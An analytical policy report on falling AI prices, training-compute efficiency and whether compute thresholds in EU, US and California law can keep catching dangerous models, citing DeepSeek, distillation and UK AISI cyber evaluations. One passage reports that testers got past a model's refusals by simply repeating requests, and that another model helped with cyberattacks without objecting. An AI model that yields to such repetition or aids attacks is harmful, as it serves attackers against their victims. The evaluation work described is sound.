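Tenfold a year is a reasonable round figure for how fast the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score is falling, but a poor one for AI prices in general, and the evidence on the price of completing a task is unsettled. Zhu tried to build a per-task index, but none of its intervals excludes zero change, and the current version of the paper withdraws an earlier per-task result. The problem was that the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so the index could not register changes in a model's own token use. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so they cannot be used to test it.

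### What goes into a price

The price of a token depends on how much computation it takes to produce, what each operation costs, and the seller's margin. Any of the three can fall without the others. In September 2022, for instance, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 per million tokens without introducing a new model.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much each part contributed. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are public, so competition should hold its price near the cost of running it. They therefore attributed the gap between the trend for all models and the trend for open-weight models to shrinking margins. On the mathematics benchmark, costs fell 11.7-fold a year for all models and 4.7-fold for open-weight ones, which makes margins worth a factor of about 2.5. They assumed that cheaper hardware contributed a factor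 of 1.43. That leaves about 3.3 for algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation. (The hardware figure of 1.3 from the previous section would leave 3.6.)

The size of the margin effect is doubtful. The same calculation gives a factor of only 1.15 on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI looked for clear evidence that thinner profit margins explained the price falls it reported and found none.

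Appenzeller explains two of the technical causes. One is quantisation, which means running a model with less precise numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 makes the same chip at least four times as fast. The other is smaller models. By late 2024, a model with 1 billion parameters could outperform one with 175 billion from three years earlier, largely because developers had trained the small one on far more text than researchers once thought worthwhile.

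### Prices for running models and laws about training them

The price of a model's answers has no effect on its training compute, so changing the price can't move the model across a compute threshold. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is still above the American threshold after its developer cuts prices tenfold. California's vetoed SB 1047 did include a cost test, but it applied to the cost of training.

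Thinner margins, cheaper chips and quantising a finished model can all lower prices without changing training compute. A smaller model can also be cheaper to run without needing less compute to train. Under the formula from the first section, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations. A model with 5 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs the same number. If the longer training, on better data, brings the small model up to the large one's scores, its owner could charge a twentieth of the price, because it does a twentieth of the arithmetic for each token. A developer who expects many customers may even use more training compute than the target score requires, to make each later answer cheaper.

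So critics can't put the price trend into the formula C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ. At most, the algorithmic part of the fall in prices, a factor of about 3, could apply to training. Even that part measures savings in running models, and some of those savings may not carry over to training, as with the small model above. Ho's 2026 best guess for training efficiency is also a factor of 10, but he did not derive it from prices, so critics who want to use that number should cite the research on training.

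### Buying capability at run time

Cheap inference matters more directly because developers can use it in place of training. A model may do better if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best one. Altman offers a rule of thumb, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Treating the two kinds of compute separately gives

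capability = a × ln(training compute) + b × ln(inference compute per answer)

where a and b measure how much each kind contributes. If a and b are equal, a developer can cut training compute a hundredfold and make up for it with a hundred times as much inference per answer. If a is twice b, the inference has to rise ten-thousandfold.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a similar example in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. Nobody has measured that ratio for a dangerous ability, but the example helps show who would gain from using less compute in training and more when the model answers.

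Suppose the large model has 10¹² parameters. According to earlier Epoch AI work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute. A model with a hundredth of the training compute therefore has about 10¹¹ parameters. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations on the large model and 2 × 10¹⁵ on the small one. A hundred times the large model's inference compute is 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough for the small model to make a thousand attempts.

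At the rental price and utilisation assumed in the first section, the costs are as follows.

| | Large model, one attempt | Small model, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
| Training cost | $139 million | $1.39 million |
| Inference per answer | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations | 2 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Cost per answer | $0.03 | $2.80 |

The small model's extra inference costs cancel out its training savings after about 50 million answers. A company with a popular product would pass that point and be better off training the large model. Someone who needs a thousand answers would spend $2,800 on inference and save more than $137 million on training. The small model therefore suits a developer with a few very valuable tasks, such as a group planning one attack, which could afford the inference at today's prices. Falling prices matter more for uses that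 need a great many answers, such as running thousands of automated hackers at once. A hundredfold increase in inference would cost no more than the original amount after two years if prices fell tenfold a year, but only after about nine years if they fell 1.7-fold a year.

Repeated attempts have limits, though. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

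1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, a thousand attempts will succeed at least once about 86 per cent of the time. If it has no chance, more attempts won't help, so sampling cannot create an ability that the model lacks altogether. The user must also be able to recognise the right answer among a thousand. That is easy when the answer is a program that can be tested by trying to break into a computer, and much harder when it is a biological protocol that someone has to try in a laboratory.

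It is also unclear how much of recent progress came from spending more at run time. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. On mathematics and software the difference was much smaller, between 12 and 14 per cent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the length of the longest tasks that models could complete within a cost limit, and found that it doubled at similar rates whether the limit was tight or loose. If that is right, most of the improvement in the abilities Redwood measured came without extra spending at run time.

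### Cheap training data and wider access

Developers also use inference to make training data for distillation and for reinforcement learning, in which the model must attempt tasks many times. At $20 per million tokens, the price of GPT-3.5 in 2022, a trillion tokens of artificial text would have cost $20 million. At $0.07 per million, they would cost $70,000, or somewhat more because sellers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads.

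Generating such data counts towards the EU threshold, but may add little to the total. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10²² operations to produce a trillion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of the threshold. The saving is smaller for the data that frontier developers want most. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks needs long attempts by strong models, and Gundlach and colleagues think its cost probably rises with the cost of running frontier benchmarks.

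Lower prices also make a given capability available to more people. Appenzeller calculates that a person who talked for ten hours a day, every day, could have a model of GPT-3's class process every word for about $2 a year. If a capability is harmful, more people could try to misuse it, even though the model and its training compute have not changed. If the model is above the threshold, its developer already has duties, and the number of users affects only how much those duties matter. If it is below, the capability spreads without those duties. Rising frontier costs could, however, restrict the newest capabilities to customers with large budgets for a time.

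### No duty on inference

In September 2026 Ansari reviewed how three regimes treat inference: the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI. All three base their duties on training compute, or something close to it, and Ansari found that none attaches a duty to inference. The review doesn't cover the American state laws, but California's definition has the same result because it counts later modifications of a model but not its use.

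"No duty" needs some qualification. The AI Act's rule on generated training data is a partial exception, and developers above the thresholds must report serious incidents, which may well happen while customers are using the model.

Regulators who wanted a duty on inference could build on existing tools. Ansari lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. They also assume a cooperative company and users of limited skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running its own models, and someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in safeguards. A cloud company can identify the few customers who book very large training runs far more easily than it can judge many small automated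 requests, and reading those requests intrudes on users' privacy. The company also cannot monitor models that people run on their own machines.

Suppose a developer trained the small model in the example with 10²⁴ operations and then had it attempt every problem a thousand times. Under the present rules, the developer would have none of the duties that come with crossing a compute threshold, unless the European Commission designated the model individually.

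## Can dangerous models be trained below a fixed threshold?

The developer in that example made up for a small training run with heavy use of the finished model. Better training methods could take a dangerous model below the threshold without any extra inference. The critics' argument has five steps:

1. Some capability is dangerous at an absolute level: whoever has it can do serious harm, however good everyone else's models are.
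2. The training compute needed for this capability keeps falling.
3. So for any fixed threshold, a time comes when developers can reach the capability with less compute than the threshold.
4. The law picks out models by that threshold alone.
5. From that time on, the law misses dangerous models.

If C₀ is the compute used in the first run with the capability and L is the threshold, the earlier formula C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ falls to L after this many years:

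t = ln(C₀ / L) / ln g

A capability that first appears at 5 × 10²⁶ operations would become trainable below a threshold of 10²⁶ after about 18 months if training efficiency triples each year (g = 3), and after a little over 8 months if it increases tenfold each year (g = 10). These rates are the two ends of the working range from the efficiency estimates.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. "Keeps falling" must mean falling as far as L. The third step would fail if no method could produce the capability with fewer than 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but nobody knows what the minimum is. The fourth step is false in the European Union, where the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its capabilities, but it is true of the American definitions of a frontier model. The first premise is true of some dangers and doubtful for others, and most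 of the disagreement is about that premise.

### Small models that beat large ones

The best-known version of the argument is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its chips, still uses her description of the problem.

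As evidence, Hooker lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. A growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. Hooker credits techniques that add little to a model's own training compute, including cleaner data, fine-tuning and training on the outputs of stronger models.

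Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, though. Meta reported training Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers reported 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama took 7.2 × 10²³ operations and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴. Falcon had more than 22 times the parameters but used only about five times the compute, so Llama won partly because Meta trained it for much longer. Shah's complaint that developers train for the test may also apply to the leaderboard scores. Both models were far below the legal thresholds. Her examples show that size is a loose guide to ability, but not that a small model can do what a dangerous large one does.

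Hooker has other objections that don't depend on small models outperforming larger ones. A compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. A new design as important as the transformer could make any threshold irrelevant. She also found that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Some harms that grow with scale, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, already occur far below both thresholds.

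Specialised models, such as those for code or biology, make the problem worse because they usually need less compute than general ones. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid the 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biology by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B, a science model, can work with biological sequences although they were not the main part of what it was trained on.

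Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the California bill partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He gave no example of such a model. His objection doesn't depend on training becoming more efficient, because a specialised model that takes little compute from the start is already below the threshold. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

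### DeepSeek-V3

Three months after the veto, DeepSeek gave the critics a stronger case. Its V3 model is a mixture of experts, meaning that its parameters are divided among many sub-networks and only a few of these process any given token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

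6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the compute set as the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek reported that the model performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, had taken about six times as much compute to train.

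The hardware figures are consistent with this total. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, so each chip did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is 34 per cent of the round peak speed of 10¹⁵ assumed in the first section, which is a believable utilisation.

Hooker recommended counting every expert in such a model, not only the active ones. If that means putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula, V3's total rises to 6 × 10²⁵, six times the European threshold. But the chips never did most of those operations. Each expert trains only on its own share of the tokens, and the active-parameter formula already includes that work. A law that counts operations used in training should therefore use the lower figure.

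V3 became famous for costing less than $6 million. The report's own breakdown is as follows.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Because the estimate counts only chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 each, it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the 2,048-chip cluster. Nor does it include the cost of training the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 during post-training.

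So a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have produced V3 in December 2024. The work left out of that figure matters much less to the threshold, since the laws count work on the model itself, not a company's whole research budget. Even if a regulator counted the extra work, it would have to be about 29 times the size of the final training run to bring V3 up to 10²⁶ operations.

### The same sum for 2026

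Several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come with enough published detail to repeat the calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures for the two V4 models, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives those for the newest model. The totals cover pre-training only.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
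| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 43% | 4.3% |

Pre-training left V4-Pro only 3 × 10²³ operations short of the European threshold, about 3 per cent of the compute it had already used. The EU counts cumulative compute, so post-training may well have taken the model over the threshold. DeepSeek's post-training was long: it trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, then distilled them into one. V4-Pro is clearly below the American threshold, which it would reach only if post-training used more than nine times as much compute as pre-training.

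GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, has 40 billion active parameters according to Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the same number that *GLM-5* (2026) gives for the original model in the series. A model of that size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations and 417 trillion to reach 10²⁶. The second figure is more than nine times the largest corpus in the table, so the pre-training of GLM-5.2 was almost certainly below the American threshold too.

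The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested these two models for skill in cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares them with older closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months before it, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

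AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model in cyber skills even when it came out. The headline gap of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

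So developers can now train a model with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations that matches, at least on short cyber tasks, the best models from about half a year earlier. That supports the second and third steps of the argument. But Anthropic has not published the training compute of the older closed models, so the evidence doesn't show that they were above the threshold. It also doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is dangerous in the sense of the first premise, because on average the model stalled around a third of the way through the simulated attack, even with no active defenders on the network.

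The results also cover only the period before April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would catch up between August and November, but AISI says its measurements can't predict whether they will. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, had not caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American equivalent, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without objecting.

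The compute requirement still appears to be falling. DeepSeek says that the base model of its newest release, V4.1-Flash, is comparable before post-training to the V4-Pro base model in knowledge, reasoning and coding. If so, the compute needed to reach that level fell by a factor of about 2.2 in the five months between the two models, or about sevenfold a year. This is weak evidence because it rests on one pair of models and the developer's own tests, but the annual figure is within the range of 3 to 10.

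### Compute outside the count

All these totals cover only a model's own training run. In a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that this compute accounts for a shrinking share of what makes a model capable. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute. Since then, developers have come to rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training.

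Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce predictions, and train the student on those predictions. Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the last. The student may learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that actually came next.

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. The teacher has a trillion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The student has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher also processes each of those 20 trillion tokens once, using two operations per parameter.

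| What the rule counts | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Running the teacher takes a lot of compute here because a very large model has to process all the student's training data. The 8-billion-parameter model in the previous section produced a trillion tokens using a tiny fraction of that compute.

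Meta's recent practice shows how even the figure in the middle row can shrink. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small open-weight model whose developers recorded the predictions of a larger model, Muse Spark, while Muse Spark was in pre-training. For the first 95 per cent of its pre-training, the small model learned only to match those predictions. Muse Spark had to make them anyway, so recording them took little extra compute.

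Generating synthetic data can also take a large share of the compute. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training material for phi-4, which took about a quarter of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. According to the article, existing rules leave these out too.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 keep the AI Act's broad count of training compute, which includes compute used to generate synthetic data. The American executive order did not count that compute, and California's definition does not mention it. Neither the AI Act nor California's law expressly adds the full compute used to train a separate teacher model to the student model's total.

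If a teacher model's training compute were added to its student's total, a tiny spelling checker distilled from a frontier model would count as using more than 10²⁶ operations and legally become a frontier model itself. A company that buys another's outputs also usually cannot find out how much compute was used to train the model that produced them. Leaving out the teacher's compute ignores part of the reason for the student's ability, but including all of it would make the total nearly useless for telling students apart.

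The missing compute also makes the threshold harder to correct. Epoch AI notes that governments could update the threshold from time to time if better pre-training algorithms were the only change. But researchers don't know how much each newer method adds to capability or how the methods interact, so it isn't clear what a new threshold should count.

### The largest runs come first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave the main reply before Hooker wrote. They accept that capabilities spread as training gets cheaper, and call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same progress also has a performance effect, in which a developer who spends as much as before gets a better model.

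The argument divides AI developers into three groups. Large investors spend heavily to advance the frontier, secondary actors such as ordinary technology companies spend moderately, and individuals and academics spend little. As efficiency improves, large investors reach a new capability first, followed by secondary actors and then individuals and academics. By the time the last group reaches it, the large investors have developed something better. The gap widens if the large investors also increase their spending or keep their best methods secret.

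On this view, a threshold near the frontier helps early on, by covering the first models with a dangerous capability so that someone examines them and warns others. The critical period, as Pilz and colleagues call it, is the time between the discovery of the capability and its spread to malicious actors. They claim only that oversight of the largest investors addresses the worst risks "at least for a time".

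*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer the month after Newsom's veto, applies the same idea to regulation. It defends thresholds as a way to find "anticipated" risks, which come from capabilities that models don't yet have but may soon develop. The regulator sets the threshold just above the compute used to train the best current models and requires dangerous-capability tests of any model that exceeds it. If the tests find no dangerous capabilities, the regulator can raise the threshold before the next generation. Restrictions would depend on the test results rather than on compute.

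Testing every new model directly would catch some that this filter misses. Transformer objects that it would also require thousands of evaluations of harmless models, which many start-ups could not afford. The article explicitly does not address what to do once smaller models have dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't contradict the five-step argument, which is about that later stage.

Capabilities do not always appear first in the largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not flag a dangerous tool of that size, and Newsom was worried about small, specialised models of this kind.

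Reasoning training is a less clear-cut exception. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions from the previous section, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original training compute. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, and took about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model, V3. The total was about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, still below both thresholds. A modest amount of extra training can therefore make an existing model much more capable. However, OpenAI, one of the largest spenders, released the first such model, and Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute.

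### How long the warning lasts

The earlier formula also gives the length of the warning, which depends on how far above the threshold the first dangerous model is. If that model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, regulators would have between 8 and 18 months before others could reach the same capability without triggering the law. If it took 2 × 10²⁶, they would have only 4 to 8 months.

A capability that has just fallen below the threshold is still too expensive for many developers. At the rental price from the first section, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations costs about $695 million. When the requirement has fallen to 10²⁶, a run still costs around $100 million, so the first developers the law doesn't cover would be other well-funded companies. A group with $1 million to spend could afford the capability only after about two and a half years at g = 10, or almost five years at g = 3, if hardware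 keeps getting 1.3 times cheaper a year.

Those estimates assume that everyone trains their own model. If one of the well-funded companies publishes its model's parameters, the group with $1 million doesn't need to train anything. Pilz and colleagues list publication and theft among the ways a capability can spread without new training. AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months between closed models and ones that anyone can download, so for cyberattacks that gap is a better guide to the critical period than the price of a training run. A company can't undo publication, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request.

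The models are also cheap to run. A 100-million-token attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### What defenders can do with it

Half a year's warning helps a lot if the danger depends on how attackers compare with defenders, as it often does in computer security. A company with access to a frontier model can search its own software for flaws and repair them before attackers can find them with a weaker open-weight model. If attackers stay six months behind and both sides improve at the same rate, defenders keep their lead even as attackers become more skilled. In that case the first premise is false, because a capability that was dangerous in April may do little harm in November.

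This works only for defenders who have access to the best models and install the repairs in time. Hospitals and small firms may take longer than six months to install them. The lead also shrinks if a capability reaches a point where better models are no more useful, though Pilz and colleagues point out that large investors could still run many more copies of their models for defence.

Someone also has to act on the warning. Pilz and his colleagues want leading developers to share what they find with governments, and governments to prepare for the spread of each dangerous capability. The American laws do part of this by requiring reports on new models and incidents. One important warning in 2026 didn't need a compute threshold. AISI identified the jump in April by testing a few leading companies' models, in a country with no statute on frontier AI.

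For some harms, having a better model than the attacker gives little protection. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, even a much better protein model may not find a cure for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In such cases the attacker only needs to reach a fixed level of ability, so the number of people who have reached it matters more than who reached it first.

Suppose each holder of such a capability independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it for mass harm in a given year. The chance that at least one of n holders does so is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.3 per cent a year for three frontier developers and 63 per cent for a thousand holders. A threshold that covers only the three developers barely lowers the 63 per cent risk, however early it revealed the capability.

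Governments could still use the warning to control the other things an attacker needs. Making a pathogen, for example, takes laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA as well as a model's advice, and Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on equipment and screening of DNA orders. If a government can put these in place within the critical period, early detection may prevent the harm even after the capability has spread. But Pilz and colleagues concede that if an individual could do enormous damage with a model and little else, oversight of compute and better defences might both be inadequate, and governments might have to restrict the development of such models altogether.

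## Does cheaper AI lead to less computing or more?

Even if a capability takes less compute each year, developers may do more computing in total. People use more of something when it gets cheaper, and if use grows enough, the total rises. A defender of compute thresholds can reply that developers will use the compute they save to build stronger models, so the most capable models will stay above the threshold.

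### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared even though James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for the same work. Steam power had become cheaper, so many more industries found it worth using. A rise in the total use of a resource caused by using it more efficiently is now called the Jevons effect, or Jevons paradox.

Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls by a factor p, use rises by a factor p^e. Spending is price times use, so it changes by a factor of

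p^e / p = p^(e − 1)

Spending therefore rises only if e is greater than 1. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) apply this condition to AI in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* and treat spending as the measure of resources used.

Total operations can rise even when spending falls, because only the part of the price fall that comes from better algorithms reduces the operations needed for each answer. If algorithms account for a factor q of the fall in price, total operations change by a factor of p^e / q, and they grow whenever e is above ln q / ln p. For a tenfold price fall with q = 3, roughly the algorithmic part estimated in the research on prices, e only has to exceed 0.48.

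| After a tenfold price fall | e = 0.8 | e = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers bought | 6.3 times as many | 20 times as many |
| Spending | Falls 37% | Doubles |
| Operations, if algorithms account for a factor of 3 | 2.1 times as many | 6.7 times as many |
| Operations, if algorithms account for the whole fall | Fall 37% | Double |

### Two replies to DeepSeek

The idea entered the AI debate in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded on Apple's App Store. Investors worried that good models would need fewer chips. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* describes a sharp sell-off in the shares of AI companies, especially the chip designer Nvidia.

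On 27 January Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would soar as it became more efficient and accessible. He gave no figures, and because Microsoft rents out computing, he was also forecasting his own company's sales.

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that developers reinvest the savings from efficiency gains in stronger models. He granted that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American frontier models at lower cost, but he described such gains as a normal part of the field. He concluded that DeepSeek's success did not weaken the case for American controls on chip exports to China.

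Only Amodei's claim bears directly on training thresholds, because he was talking about companies that train models, while Nadella was talking about customers who run them. Reinvesting the savings from more efficient algorithms doesn't by itself make training runs bigger. At the rental price used earlier, a developer that spends $139 million on a run of 10²⁶ operations could get the same model for about $46 million once algorithms are three times as efficient. If it spends $139 million again, it gets a better model, but the run still takes 10²⁶ operations. The run grows only if chips get cheaper or the budget rises.

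### Growth in spending and use

The training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Cheaper chips explain only about a 1.3-fold increase a year, so spending on the largest training runs must have grown almost fourfold a year. Savings from better algorithms can't have paid for that growth, because reinvesting all of them only keeps a budget constant.

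Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, puts spending on AI infrastructure at roughly 2 per cent of GDP a year. Much of it is a bet on future demand, since some companies borrow to build data centres before they have tenants. Falling prices could slow construction. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds for such projects vulnerable if token prices fall.

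Customers' use of AI has grown quickly too. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the consulting firm Bain's finding that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number consumed grew by 450 per cent. Customers were then using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, so spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called the wider trend "Jevons paradox in action".

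If the price fall caused all of the growth in Bain's figures, the elasticity is ln 5.5 / ln 2, or about 2.5, which would be a very strong Jevons effect. But models also improved during 2025, and companies gave them longer tasks that used more tokens per request. If these changes alone would have quadrupled use at the old price, the price fall accounts for only the remaining factor of 5.5 / 4, or about 1.4, and the elasticity is about 0.46. Bain's two figures are consistent with both estimates. Investment makes the effect of price even harder to isolate, because it pays for better models, which raise demand, and for new data centres, whose owners may cut prices to fill them.

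Rogelberg also reports that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing an index from the data company Silicon Data. But Citadel Securities, a trading firm, describes that index as a measure of the price and mix of tokens. If that is right, the index could rise because customers had moved to more expensive models, so its doubling doesn't show that total spending doubled.

By September 2026 the spending figures fit a simple Jevons story less well. American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down 41 per cent from $1.15 in March, according to Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. The fall was partly due to customers switching to cheaper models. The top 1 per cent of spenders, who account for about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August.

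Those firms may still have bought more tokens. Since the beginning of August, the average price Ramp's customers paid had fallen 38 per cent for OpenAI and 22 per cent for Anthropic. If the biggest spenders saw price falls in that range, they bought roughly 15 to 45 per cent more tokens per employee while spending less. An elasticity below 1 would produce that pattern, though one month of data proves little. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computing, because smaller models usually do fewer operations per token.

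OpenAI's revenue doesn't settle the question either. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that revenue from businesses grew 32 per cent from June to July, and that the company had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent. The cut came on 30 July, so it can't explain much of the growth. Roytburg adds that the growth seems to have come from OpenAI gaining market share, which would mean some of the revenue moved from other companies.

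### Estimates of the elasticity

To measure an elasticity, researchers need prices to change for some reason other than a change in demand or quality. Demirer and colleagues came closest with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. Several companies may host the same open-source model there at different prices. Comparing them holds the quality of the model constant. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

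log(daily tokens) = −e × log(price) + other features of the service + fixed effects

The other features include speed and how much text the service can handle at once. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between hosts and any daily change in demand for a model.

With 32,539 daily observations, their preferred version gives an elasticity of 1.11. A version with fewer controls gives 1.08, and one that ignores quality differences between models gives 0.55. The standard error on the preferred estimate is 0.22, so a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 1.5, and the elasticity could be above or below 1.

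Even a precise estimate would be too high for the market as a whole. When one host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other hosts of the same model, and their switching adds nothing to total use. Demirer and colleagues therefore read the result as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. They don't rule one out in the long run, since companies may take years to reorganise their work around cheaper AI. They also warn that OpenRouter's software often chooses the host automatically, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers.

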